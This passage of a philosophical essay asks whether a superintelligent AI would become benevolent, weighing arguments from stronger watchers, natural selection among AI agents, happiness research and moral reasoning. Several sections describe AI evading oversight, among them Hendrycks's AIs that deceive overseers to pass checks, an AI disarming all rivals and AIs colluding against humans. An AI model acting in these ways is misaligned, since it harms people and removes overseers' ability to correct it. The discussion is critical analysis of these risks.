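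Cannon also argues that evolutionary pressures have made humans more benevolent and would act on a superintelligence too. He suspects that a civilization can't survive long enough to become vastly more capable unless it also becomes more benevolent. This is plausible for a civilization in which many members have weapons that could destroy all the others, because they would have to learn to live together. But those members are equals in Hobbes's sense, and a single agent that had disarmed everyone else would not be under the same pressure.

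It might still collapse eventually, through some error that a freer society would have caught. That would prove Waser's "eventually" right, but it would not help people who had already died. Cannon himself accepts Fox's conclusion that people should carefully engineer benevolence into a superintelligence rather than wait for it to emerge.

### Something stronger still

Even an agent that dominates everyone it knows may not be the strongest agent there is. It might one day meet a more powerful one from elsewhere in the universe, or one might already be watching it. If the stronger agent judged others by how they had treated the weak, having treated the weak well would help protect the dominant agent.

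How likely must this be to make kindness worthwhile? Suppose that treating weaker agents well costs an agent a fraction *k* of everything it could otherwise have. Suppose also that there is a probability *s* that a stronger agent will destroy it if it has mistreated the weak, and will otherwise leave it alone. Good treatment is then worth 1 − *k* and mistreatment 1 − *s*, so good treatment is better when

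*s* > *k*.

For a very ambitious agent, *k* could be tiny. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. An agent that expected to use all of them could leave people the Sun and its planets by giving up about one part in 100 billion, so even a minute chance of punishment would be enough reason to spare them. An agent that cared mainly about the next few decades could expect to use little more than the Earth, and people use a lot of that. If sparing them meant giving up half of what it wanted, it would have enough reason to do so only if it thought punishment more likely than not.

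Distance in time also raises the required probability. If an agent discounts the future by 1% per century, an event 100,000 years away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as one today. For the agent with the galaxy, the required chance would rise to about 1 in 4 million. That is still small, but an agent that takes such small chances seriously must also consider the chance that kindness will harm it. A stronger agent might reward ruthlessness. It might also take whatever it can from anyone too weak to resist, in which case the resources used to protect people would have been better used for defense. Kindness is in the agent's interest only if the chance that it will save the agent exceeds the chance that it will ruin the agent by more than *k*.

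It is hard to say which is more likely. If a civilization that has made room for weaker neighbors meets one that has seized everything within reach, the first may have more allies and the second more resources. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so older civilizations would have had plenty of time to arise. But nobody has found any sign of them, and they may be extremely rare or too far away to matter. A more intelligent agent would be better able to find out, and might learn that it has nothing to fear. The fear of being watched is similarly useful only while the agent can't tell whether anyone is watching.

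An agent that knows it is the strongest can't expect a stronger one to reward its kindness, so it lacks this reason to be kind. If the second strongest knows this, it can't expect a reward from the strongest, so it lacks the reason too, and the same goes for the third. This resembles Ana and Ben's twelve swaps, in which cooperation unraveled from the last round backward. Uncertainty can prevent the unraveling here too, as long as no agent can be confident that it is at or near the top.

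Another version of the argument doesn't require the stronger agent to know how anyone has behaved. The agent reasons that everyone must choose whether to spare those weaker than themselves, and that agents stronger than it will reason as it does. If it spares the weak, it can expect stronger agents to spare it. This extends Hofstadter's superrationality to players of unequal power, which makes it harder to accept. Hofstadter's players faced identical problems, but a stronger agent may notice that it has less to fear than the agents below it and choose differently.

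Even if one of these versions succeeds, it's unclear what code of conduct it would favor, because the agent doesn't know the standards of the judge it wants to please. The judge might protect all weaker creatures, only those above a certain level of intelligence, or only those that resemble itself. An agent could draw the line just below its own level and hope that stronger agents will draw it in the same place, which would leave humans unprotected. If the judge protects every creature that can suffer, it would judge humans harshly for killing tens of billions of farm animals a year, and an agent that wanted to please it might have reason to stop humans from doing so.

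An agent that treats weaker agents well as insurance has reason to do only as much as the judge requires. Keeping a few thousand people alive in a reserve might satisfy the judge just as well as leaving eight billion people free to run their own affairs. At best, the argument gives a powerful agent a reason to tolerate weaker ones when that takes little sacrifice. It gives much less reason to respect their wishes, or to help them when helping takes a lot of resources.

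### Selection among competing AI agents

So far this section has considered how a powerful agent would choose to act. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it matters more which agents survive and spread. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how successfully they spread. Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet these conditions because companies and armies will compete to use the most effective ones and copy those that succeed.

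He gives the example of a company whose AI has the rule "don't break the law" and a less scrupulous rival whose AI has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI will rarely need to break the law, but it has every option the first has and more. Over time it should do better, and others will copy it. Developers who build altruistic agents may therefore lose to developers who don't. AI generations could also pass in minutes, so selection might change AIs far faster than it changes animals.

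Hendrycks considers several ways in which evolution has produced cooperation and argues that most would not help people. An AI would have reason to return favors only while people had something to offer it. Humans, for example, often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. Selection can also favor helping relatives, if they are related closely enough that the benefit to them outweighs what the helper gives up. But AIs would be much more closely related to one another than to us. We are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Competition between groups can favor loyalty within each group, but it also favors hostility to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees. AIs might therefore cooperate very well with each other but not with people.

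Hendrycks's argument is weaker where people control which AIs are copied. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by choosing which ones reproduced, and buyers could likewise refuse to use AIs that cheat. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken this control. Companies that check their AIs' work carefully will be slower than those that don't, and an AI that deceives its overseers can pass their checks. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how easily people can detect deception and how much they lose by it. Companies will look harder for an honest AI if they lose heavily from its crimes than if they profit from them.

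Success in spreading also doesn't show that an agent is well off. Hendrycks himself notes that selection doesn't maximize wellbeing and that AIs locked in an endless struggle might waste resources and suffer. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma with many players and would have the same reason as Kant's devils to set up an authority that punishes offenders.

Hendrycks mentions one of the more promising remedies, institutions in which cooperators band together to stop others from exploiting them. This would recreate the situation Hobbes described, in which the weak can kill the strong by joining forces. Several AIs of similar power might restrain any one of them that tried to dominate the rest. They might even protect people, if they took an attack on people as a sign that the attacker would turn on them next. But they could also decide that they can't predict how an AI will treat other AIs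 from how it treats humans, much as people do not usually distrust a neighbor for eating beef.

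## Whether moral conduct makes the agent's own life go better

Repeated dealings, reputation and the fear of stronger agents give an agent reasons to be moral only because of how others will respond. Moral conduct might also benefit the agent directly, as exercise benefits a runner even when nobody is watching. If so, an agent that nobody can catch or punish could still be worse off for acting badly. Plato relied on this kind of benefit in his answer to the story of Gyges's ring.

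### What makes a life go well

Whether moral conduct benefits the agent depends partly on what wellbeing consists of. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit sorted the answers into three kinds of theory, and philosophers still use his classification.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. If an accountant steals from her clients' pensions for thirty years without anyone finding out, hedonism implies that the thefts are bad for her only if they make her feel worse, for example through guilt or worry. If she feels neither and enjoys the money, the thefts are good for her on this view.

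According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The accountant therefore failed at something that mattered to her if she wanted to be an honest person, but succeeded if she only wanted to be rich.

Desire theories have trouble with unselfish desires. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a serious illness and wanting her to recover. Years later she does, but he never hears of it. Her recovery does not seem to have made his own life go better. And if every satisfied desire counted, a soldier who died to save his friends, because he wanted that most, would have sacrificed nothing. Many defenders therefore count only desires about one's own life, which would include wanting to be a good friend but might exclude wanting distant strangers to be well.

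According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and moral goodness. If moral goodness is on the list, the accountant missed out on one of these goods, however she felt. But she may have gained more of the others by using the money to study and to raise her children well. Someone who doubts that morality benefits her will also doubt that it belongs on the list.

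On the first two theories, whether morality benefits an agent depends on what that agent happens to enjoy or want. An objective list theory could imply that morality benefits every mind, but immorality could still benefit an agent overall unless moral goodness outweighed everything else on the list.

### Plato and Aristotle

Plato argued that justice is the health of the soul. In the *Republic*, he divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, the part that gets angry and wants honor. A person is just when each part does its own work and reason rules the other two. In an unjust person the parts fight each other. Socrates compares this to illness, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd to ask whether injustice makes a person better off, since people don't think life is worth living with a ruined body, whatever luxuries they have. Plato later describes a tyrant who can take anything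 he likes, but one overgrown desire rules him, he has no real friends, and he is afraid of everyone around him.

An invulnerable tyrant would have no reason to be afraid, so only the inner disorder would matter to him. The philosopher David Sachs argued in 1963 that this part of Plato's case has a gap. Plato defines justice as order within the soul, but Glaucon had asked about theft, fraud and murder. An embezzler who never acts on impulse seems to have an orderly soul.

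Plato could reply that people ruled by reason love learning, and that a strong desire for one thing weakens desires for others. Such people would not care enough about money to steal it. But this does not explain why they would help anyone. Plato's philosophers would rather study than govern, and his ideal city has to compel them to take their turn. When Glaucon objects that this makes their lives worse, Socrates answers that the law is meant to make the whole city happy. Plato seems to accept here that a just person can lose something by being just.

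Aristotle thought virtue was part of happiness and not only a means to it. His word for happiness, *eudaimonia*, is closer to "flourishing" than to a pleasant mood. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that a good flute player is one who plays well, and that a good human life likewise consists of doing well what is characteristic of human beings, which is to live by reason. Courage, generosity and justice are part of doing this well. Aristotle also thought that virtuous people enjoy acting virtuously, and that nobody who gives reluctantly is really generous.

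Aristotle thought that happiness requires friends, health and some money as well as virtue, and he called it nonsense to say that a good man is happy while being tortured. He admitted that a good man loses more than others by dying in battle, because his life is more worth living and he knows it. He still held that someone who dies for his friends gets something better than he gives up, since he chooses one great and noble act over many trivial ones. This argument will persuade only readers who already think that noble action is good for the person who performs it.

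### Sidgwick's two kinds of reason

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a hedonist about wellbeing, did not think that virtue and self-interest could be fully reconciled. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it is rational for each person to seek their own greatest happiness over their whole life, and also rational for them to treat their own happiness as no more important than anyone else's.

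Suppose a doctor can leave a city before an epidemic arrives, or stay, at serious risk to her own life, and save twenty patients. She has a prudential reason to leave and an impartial reason to stay. Sidgwick could find no further principle to decide between them, and he called this problem the dualism of practical reason.

The conflict between duty and self-interest would disappear if doing one's duty always made one happier. Sidgwick considered legal penalties, public opinion, and the pleasures of sympathy and a clear conscience as reasons why it might. He thought selfish people miss a great deal of happiness, but he observed that hardly anyone feels for humanity in general what they feel for a spouse, a child or a close friend. The doctor's sympathy for her own children might make her leave.

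Sidgwick concluded that duty and happiness would always coincide only if something like a just God arranged it, and he was not willing to assume this merely because it would make ethics tidier. He ended the first edition of his book by saying that the search for a perfect ideal of rational conduct was bound to fail. He softened the wording in later editions but never solved the problem. If he was right, greater intelligence would not solve it either, because the doctor is not mistaken about the facts or her own interests.

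### Spending money on others

Psychologists can test how much happiness people get from helping others. In 2008 Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton reported a survey of 632 Americans. Those who spent more on gifts and charity were happier, and this link was about as strong as the one between happiness and income. Spending on oneself had no clear relation to happiness. The link between giving and happiness may exist only because happy people are more generous.

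To test whether spending money on others makes people happier, the researchers gave 46 people $5 or $20 in the morning and told them to spend it by five o'clock. They randomly assigned each person to spend the money on themselves or to spend it on somebody else or give it to charity. People who spent it on others were happier that evening, and the amount made no clear difference.

The researchers then described the experiment to 109 other students, and 69 of them expected to be happier if they spent the money on themselves. If giving does make people happier, most of these students predicted wrongly. An intelligent mind might therefore have to learn the effect of giving from data, because thinking about what it would enjoy could give it the wrong answer.

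Forty-six people is a small sample, and psychologists have since become more careful. Many now preregister their experiments, publishing their analysis plan before they collect data so they can't pick the analysis that gives the result they hoped for. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* reports a close repetition of the 2008 experiment, and *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020) reports three large preregistered experiments.

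| Experiment | People | What they did | Were the givers happier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2008 | 46 | Spent $5 or $20 | Yes |
| Close repetition | 133 | Spent money they had received | Not on the original analysis, but yes on a more direct measure of happiness |
| Preregistered, 2020 | 712 | Bought something for themselves or for a stranger in need | Yes |
| Preregistered, 2020 | 1,950 | Remembered spending money on themselves or on someone else | No |
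| Preregistered, 2020 | 5,199 | The same, with changes to make people pay more attention | Yes, but only slightly |

*The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable* reviews all 15 preregistered experiments on spending money on others that had appeared by then. It describes the evidence as somewhat mixed but concludes that the benefit is real and shows up in large samples. Aknin and Dunn worked on both the review and the original experiment, so the review is not an independent check.

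Dunn has been more skeptical about other kinds of helping. She and Dunigan Folk reviewed preregistered experiments on every kind of happiness advice and found only 48 papers, according to Scientific American's *Here's the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny*. They found evidence that spending money on others makes people happier, but no clear evidence that volunteering or random acts of kindness do. In one experiment, four weeks of being kind to others made no difference to wellbeing. Dunn says the effects in preregistered studies are generally small and compares them to a diet on which people lose about four pounds.

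Not everyone thinks reviewers should set aside so many older studies. The neuroscientist Geoffrey Bird, commenting on a related review by Folk and Dunn, told the Science Media Centre that preregistration does not make a bad study good and that researchers can combine small studies.

*Happy to help?* (Curry, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) pooled 27 experiments with 4,045 participants. On average, being kind raised people's wellbeing by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.41), which the paper puts at about 0.6 points on a happiness scale from 0 to 10. If happiness follows a bell curve in both groups, there is about a 58% chance that a randomly chosen person who had been kind would be happier than a randomly chosen person who had not, compared with 50% if kindness had no effect.

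The 2008 experiment's effect was 0.67, more than twice this average. At the other extreme, students who helped a colleague plan a course schedule felt 0.46 standard deviations worse than students who worked on their own.

Curry and colleagues found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. But the average experiment had only 79 people in each group, which gave it a 42% chance of detecting an effect of the typical size. Most participants were students in rich Western countries, and most experiments measured only immediate effects. Curry and colleagues also found that the most cited paper in the field did not report how many people had taken part, and that its data no longer exist.

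There is fairly good evidence that spending a little money on others makes people slightly happier for a short time. The evidence that kind acts in general make people happier is weaker, because preregistered experiments have not clearly confirmed it.

### Larger surveys and larger sacrifices

Studies without random assignment are much larger. *Rewards of kindness?* (2020), a meta-analysis by Hui and colleagues, covers 198,213 people and finds an average correlation of 0.13 between helping others and wellbeing, which means that helping accounts for less than 2% of the differences in wellbeing between people. The link is stronger for wellbeing in Aristotle's sense, which includes having a purpose and functioning well, than for pleasure. It is also stronger for informal help than for organized volunteering.

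*Helping hands, flourishing hearts* (Wiese, Scotney and colleagues, 2026) combined 186 results on employees who do more than their job requires, and found a stronger link than earlier work. Helping correlated at 0.34 with positive feelings and −0.11 with negative ones. But cheerful employees with good managers may be more willing to help, so the correlations don't measure how much of the good mood comes from helping.

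Living among kind people may matter more to a person's happiness than being kind. World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* (2025) found that people who expected others to return a lost wallet were happier, and that this expectation was linked to happiness almost twice as strongly as how often they did kind things themselves. This evidence is also correlational, but if the link is causal, a selfish person in an honest town would enjoy most of the benefit without contributing to it.

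This research is mainly about small favors. Typical instructions in the kindness experiments suggested holding doors open and greeting strangers in the hallway. In the spending experiments, participants gave away money the researchers had just handed them. Morality sometimes requires much more, like the doctor's decision to stay in the city. According to Medical Xpress' *When doing good boosts health, well-being* (2020), Hui thinks researchers should look for an ideal level of giving, beyond which more kindness harms the giver.

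Studies of more demanding help suggest that the benefits to the helper may not outweigh the burdens. *Cooking for others is food for the soul* (2026) reports that people felt better when they cooked for others, but that the lasting benefits were mixed. In one of its studies, people who cooked more for others also had more negative feelings, perhaps because regular cooking becomes a tiring obligation.

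*Blood donation and subjective wellbeing* (Ou-Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 601 blood donors in Guangzhou with people who had never donated. Donors had higher wellbeing than non-donors who only answered the questionnaire, but so did non-donors who had first recalled a kind act of their own. The researchers could not randomly assign people to give blood, but they did randomly choose which donors received a message saying that their blood had saved lives. The message made donors feel more capable and more connected to others, but had no direct effect on their wellbeing.

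Someone who gave only to feel good might not give much, because in the 2008 experiment, people who gave away $20 were not clearly happier than those who gave away $5.

Being moral also involves more than being generous. Much of it consists of not lying, stealing or breaking promises, and none of these experiments compared people who cheated with people who didn't. The accountant could steal from a pension fund and still enjoy giving a toy to a sick child as much as anyone else would.

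### Helping others for one's own sake

If helping others makes people happier, anyone who wants to be happy has a reason to help. But they may gain less happiness from helping if that is why they do it. Sidgwick described a general version of this paradox, in which people who aim too directly at pleasure tend to miss it because many pleasures come from being absorbed in something else.

Some evidence suggests that helping others makes the helper's own life go better. Curry and colleagues describe a study that followed volunteers over time. Those who volunteered to help others lived longer than people who did not volunteer, but those who volunteered for their own benefit did not. Curry and colleagues warn that telling people to help others because it is good for them might therefore reduce or cancel the benefit. The World Happiness Report describes a similar result, that volunteer healthcare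 workers were more satisfied with their lives if they wanted to help others, but not if their motives were selfish.

These studies did not assign motives at random, and people who volunteer to cheer themselves up may have been lonelier or in worse health to begin with. Experiments on free choice are better evidence about cause and effect. The World Happiness Report describes one in which 80 students each divided a few dollars with another person. Those who gave more were happier, but only if they had decided the amount themselves. In another, 104 students were happier after helping if the researchers had said the choice was entirely theirs than if the researchers had said they should help.

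But a person can freely choose to help for selfish reasons, so these experiments do not show that the motive has to be unselfish for the helper to benefit. In the spending experiments, people gave because a researcher had told them to, and they were still happier on average. A selfish motive may reduce the benefit but not remove it.

An agent that wants the full benefit could try to become someone who really cares about others. Unlike Parfit's stranded driver, who had to change himself and also needed another person to see that he had changed, this agent would benefit even if nobody noticed. Aristotle suggested how a person might make this change, since he thought people become just by doing just acts until they come to enjoy them. A woman who starts visiting a nursing home to feel less lonely may end up caring about the residents.

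Once Sidgwick's doctor cares about her patients, she will sometimes help them when it is bad for her, just as Kate overworks because she cares about her books. Coming to care could still be good for her overall. But she has a prudential reason to care mainly about people close to her. According to the World Happiness Report, spending money on people we are close to increases happiness more than spending it on people we know less well. The doctor might be happiest if she loved her family greatly and cared only mildly about her patients.

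### Minds without human social emotions

All of these experiments were on humans. Curry and colleagues explain the results by proposing that happiness evolved to reward behavior that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which for social primates included caring for relatives, returning favors and gaining status through generosity. If so, the pleasure of helping, like the pleasure of eating sugar, depends on the history of the species, and a mind with a different history would not come to feel it by becoming more intelligent.

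Some of the other benefits depend on having a human body. *How helping others helps us* (2026) reviews evidence that helping others is associated with less stress and better immune function. A mind without an immune system could not get the immune benefit.

Researchers have tested whether people with a history of antisocial behavior also enjoy giving. *Does Helping Promote Well-Being in At-Risk Youth and Ex-Offender Samples?* reports an experiment with 777 participants in which those who bought something for a needy child felt better than those who bought something for themselves. In a preregistered replication with 1,295 people, ex-offenders also benefited, once the researchers controlled for their initial happiness. So people who have behaved badly can also enjoy giving. But most people who have committed crimes still have ordinary human emotions, so we can infer little from these results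 about a mind that never had them.

A highly intelligent mind may not have any wellbeing to improve. If hedonism is true, a machine that feels nothing has none. If a desire theory is true, the answer depends on whether a machine's goals count as desires even when it feels nothing about them, which philosophers dispute. They also dispute whether knowledge and achievement, two common entries on objective lists, can benefit something that has no experiences. A machine without wellbeing would have no prudential reason to be moral or immoral, and Waser's argument would then apply only to its goals.

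Suppose a machine has feelings and can change what it enjoys. It could give itself a warm feeling whenever it helped somebody, but it could also get the same feeling from counting grains of sand, which would take less effort and never require a sacrifice. If it wanted only pleasure, it would have no reason to choose helping. People find it much harder to change what they enjoy, so they have more reason to look for happiness in the company of others.

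Aristotle's account does not extend to every mind either, because he based it on what is characteristic of human beings. He thought the gods were the happiest beings and that their happiness consisted of thinking. He found it absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits, since they had no need of justice.

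## Whether greater intelligence brings better moral understanding

A mind might learn what is right, and why, as it becomes more intelligent, even if moral conduct did nothing for its own wellbeing. The growth step is the claim that it will, especially in complex situations.

### Singer's escalator

Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle*, argues that altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and members of one's own community, and that reasoning turned it into an ethic that people choose and extend to a growing number of others. He compares starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator, because people cannot know beforehand how far either will take them.

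Suppose a villager wants her neighbors to let her water her field first. "Because it's good for me" won't persuade them, so she needs a reason they could accept from anybody, for example, that seedlings die sooner than grown plants. That reason also applies to a neighbor whose seedlings are drier than hers, and to people in the next village. Once she has used it, she can't reject it when they do, unless she finds some relevant difference. Singer thinks this kind of reasoning eventually leads to giving equal weight to everyone's interests.

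In much of his work, Singer tries to improve people's moral understanding by showing that their moral beliefs conflict. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) points out that most people think it seriously wrong to let a small child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes. Yet they don't condemn people who fail to save children in poor countries when doing so would cost about as much as the shoes. Most people also think it wrong to favor members of their own race, but accept that they should favor members of their own species.

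A more intelligent mind should be better at finding conflicts between its moral beliefs. Someone with 1,000 moral beliefs has 499,500 pairs to compare, and few people check more than a handful.

But Singer acknowledges that someone who is shown a conflict between their beliefs can resolve it either way. They can decide that they should help distant children, or that there is nothing wrong with leaving the child in the pond. They can even resolve the conflict about species by deciding that racism is acceptable. Consistency rules out holding certain beliefs together but doesn't determine which one to give up, so a perfectly consistent mind could care about every creature that can suffer, or only about itself.

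Also, the villager had to give a reason only because she needed her neighbors' agreement. With enough armed guards, she could have watered her field first without giving one.

### Hall's argument from history

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, argues that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter, and that machines will go further. He writes that forty thousand years ago people lived in tribes of a few hundred that were almost constantly at war. Our genes have hardly changed since then, but we can now live mostly at peace in societies that span a continent, so Hall infers that our ideas must have improved.

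Hall also cites a 2006 World Bank survey in which people in rich countries had an average wealth of $439,063. About 80% of this was intangible wealth, such as education and the rule of law. He concludes that honesty is the best policy in the long run and that smarter people are more likely to realize this. He adds that criminals tend to have low IQs.

The World Bank figures show that people are richer in countries with trustworthy institutions, but not that a cheat in such a country would be richer if he were honest. The crime figures may miss some intelligent criminals, who are probably harder to catch.

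If our genes have hardly changed, a brilliant person born 40,000 years ago probably had much the same morals as the rest of the tribe. Hall's history therefore suggests that moral progress depends more on inherited ideas than on individual intelligence. He expects AIs to inherit these ideas, because people will build AI minds entirely out of human culture. But that culture also includes propaganda and instructions for torture, so how moral the AIs become depends a lot on what they take from it.

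Hall thinks AIs could read all of moral philosophy, copy one another's experience and plan for an unlimited future. They could also lack the instinct that makes people obey cruel orders from an authority. He admits that companies will probably build selfish AIs, and that some AIs may be so much more capable than others that they have little reason to return favors. Several of the advantages he lists also come from good design, so an extremely intelligent machine could still obey cruel orders.

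One of Hall's examples of human weakness shows how intelligence could make people behave better or worse. Psychologists at Newcastle University put a price list above a box where colleagues paid for coffee on trust. They collected nearly three times as much in weeks when the list had a picture of eyes as in weeks when it had a picture of flowers. (Later studies have not consistently found this effect.) A more intelligent coffee drinker would realize that a picture can't see anyone, and might then pay every week or not at all.

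The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more recent version of the historical argument. IQ scores rose during the 20th century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. According to Big Think, Pinker suggests that there was also a "moral Flynn effect", in which better reasoning led people away from violent impulses. A reviewer for Commonweal doubts both that higher scores show greater rationality and that researchers can compare qualities like self-control across history. Self-control may mean not murdering someone in modern America, but for the Trojan hero Hector it meant overcoming his fear of death to fight Achilles.

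Moral concern also may not have expanded as steadily as these arguments assume. *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)* summarizes an essay by Gwern Branwen, who suggests that people have extended moral concern to some groups while withdrawing it from others. In many societies, for example, people once thought they owed a great deal to their dead ancestors. A defender of moral progress can reply that the dead don't need anything, so ending that concern corrected a mistake. That may be right, but people in any period would probably describe their own moral changes as corrections.

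### Pearce on understanding other minds

The philosopher David Pearce argues that real intelligence includes understanding other minds. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he calls IQ tests "mind-blind" because they ignore the ability to work out what others think and feel, an ability that helped make humans so successful. Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) quotes him as saying that a mind is ignorant if it doesn't understand that other subjects of experience are as real as it is, and that a superintelligence is by definition not ignorant.

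Pearce compares such a mind to people with mirror-touch synesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. He claims these people cannot act with hostility toward another sentient being, and he thinks a full superintelligence would have a more general form of the same ability.

The growth step is true partly by definition, because Pearce would not count a system as a full superintelligence if it could design weapons but had no idea that other beings have experiences. Such a system could still kill people. Understanding others' feelings also doesn't always make someone kinder, since a torturer needs to know what hurts. If he felt his victim's pain as his own, he would have a strong reason to stop, but he could also leave the room and have a machine continue the torture.

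In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) grants that a malevolent superintelligence is not obviously incoherent. He also writes that seeing things from every point of view would not make a mind especially friendly to humans, and that a benevolent mind might not want "killer apes" like us around in our present form. A mind that fully understood the experience of farm animals might want to change us a great deal.

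### What capability adds in complex situations

Suppose that five people share a lake with 100 fish. The fish double in number between seasons, but the lake can't hold more than 100. If each person takes 10 per season, 50 fish remain and double to 100 again, so this can continue forever. If each takes 15, 25 remain and double to 50. If they then take all 50, each has caught 25 fish in total and none are left.

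| Plan | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 | Later seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| Everyone takes 12 for as long as possible | 12 each | 12 each | 8 each | Nothing |
| Everyone takes 15, then whatever is left | 15 each | 10 each | Nothing | Nothing |

Forecasting is most useful with the second plan. Everyone catches 12 fish in each of the first two seasons, so their catches give them no warning. Someone who counted the remaining fish and understood how they breed could see after the first season that the lake would soon be empty.

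Keeping track of many people also helps. If there are only 90 fish at the start of the second season, the group took five too many in the first, but nobody can tell who took them without records of every boat. Hall expects AIs to track far more individuals than people can, and in much greater detail, which would let them choose honest partners more reliably.

A capable mind could notice when a fisherman complains about overfishing on the next lake to excuse his own catch. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) describes ethical sensitivity as the capacity to reliably detect the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. This ability to notice excuses would help with detecting those features.

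They would not remove the temptation to take more. If one person takes 15 fish while the others take 10, the lake has 90 fish in the second season, and everyone has to take eight instead of 10 for it to recover. Over the two seasons he gets 23 fish instead of 20 and the others get 18 each, so he gains three fish while the rest of the group loses eight in total.

He may foresee all of this correctly and still be better off, because the others bear most of the cost. As long as the group always lets the lake recover in the second season, he gains the same three fish whatever the others do in the first. But if all five take 15, only 25 fish remain, so they have to skip the second season and each gets 15 fish over the two seasons instead of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma with five players. A perfect forecast doesn't remove the incentive to overfish, but a fine of more than three fish would,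 if they could agree on one and enforce it.

Forecasting doesn't show the fishers how to divide the catch fairly, either. They can predict that the lake will supply 50 fish a season and still not know whether a family with eight children should get more than a man who also has a job in town.

### Better excuses

Reasoning can also help people justify what they already want to do, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Benjamin Franklin gives an example in his autobiography. He had given up meat and considered catching fish a kind of murder, until he smelled cod frying on a ship. He remembered seeing small fish inside the stomachs of larger ones, decided he could eat fish if they ate each other, and ate the cod. He remarked how convenient it is to be a reasonable creature, since one can find a reason for anything one wants to do.

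People may also reach a moral verdict first and look for reasons afterward. In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, an interview with Walker, Singer describes a story that Jonathan Haidt told to students. An adult brother and sister have sex once, using two kinds of contraception, and it has no further consequences. Most students said this was wrong but could not explain why. Some said that the children might be disabled, although the story had ruled out children. More intelligent students might have given reasons that fit the story better, but that would not show that those reasons had led them to the verdict.

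In 2013 the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues asked Americans to interpret a table of invented results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to read it correctly. When it was about gun control, being good with numbers helped mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed more than the least numerate did. Later attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success.

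A more intelligent person is better at inventing excuses but also better at seeing through them. Suppose a fisherman who wants to take 15 fish thinks of two excuses, each with a 50% chance of convincing him. The chance that at least one does is 75%. A cleverer fisherman thinks of 20 excuses, each with only a 10% chance of convincing him, but the chance that at least one does is 88%. He would fool himself less often than the first fisherman only if each excuse had less than about a 7% chance of convincing him.

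Hall, like Trivers, thinks people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. He hopes machines will understand their own motives better than people do, and that others will be able to check those motives if the machine's code is open. Both hopes depend on how people design the machines.

Other people can also check a person's reasoning. If one fisherman makes an excuse for taking more than his fair share, the other four have no wish to believe it, so they will probably spot its flaws sooner than he does. Intelligence is therefore more likely to improve moral understanding in a group whose members can criticize one another. A mind far more intelligent than everyone around it might have no critic able to follow its reasoning.

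### Tests of moral judgment

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. He sorted their reasons into stages. People at the lowest stages appeal to punishment and personal advantage, those in the middle to social approval and law, and those at the top to general principles. In the 1970s James Rest turned this approach into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. People rank the considerations that matter most in each of several dilemmas, and they score higher the more often they put principled ones near the top.

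People with more education and greater verbal ability tend to score higher. This fits the growth step, but picking out the most sophisticated statements from a list is partly a test of reading. In 1995 Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow studied gifted adolescents and concluded that verbal ability explained their high scores, with little reason to think the test measured anything else. Rest and several colleagues disputed this in 1999, arguing that scores still predicted other things, such as people's opinions on controversial public issues, after researchers allowed for verbal ability.

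Even if Rest and his colleagues are right, the test may measure something other than moral understanding. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and two colleagues found that conservative students could raise their scores by answering as they thought a left-wing radical would. They could predict which answers others would consider principled without agreeing with those answers. Similar doubts apply to the moral-reasoning scores of language models.

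According to Singer, the philosopher C. D. Broad thought ethical theory could no more teach people to act rightly than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight could teach them to play golf. Singer replies that confused concepts easily lead people astray in moral arguments, and that philosophers have practice in clearing them up. He may well be right about arguments, but someone who is excellent at them could still fail to notice that a friend is upset.

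### Müller and Cannon on reasoning about goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a truly general intelligence would be able to reason about ethics and about its own goals. They are responding to an argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

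Two premises are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon accept both but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence in their broad sense, and in the second only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals. The argument would then fail for the same reason as this one: feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark.

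Müller and Cannon consider whether instrumental intelligence would be enough for both premises. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human, threatens nobody because it evaluates only moves on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They call this moving to a wider frame. People do it all the time, as when an adult playing chess with a small child lets the child win because the point is for both to enjoy themselves.

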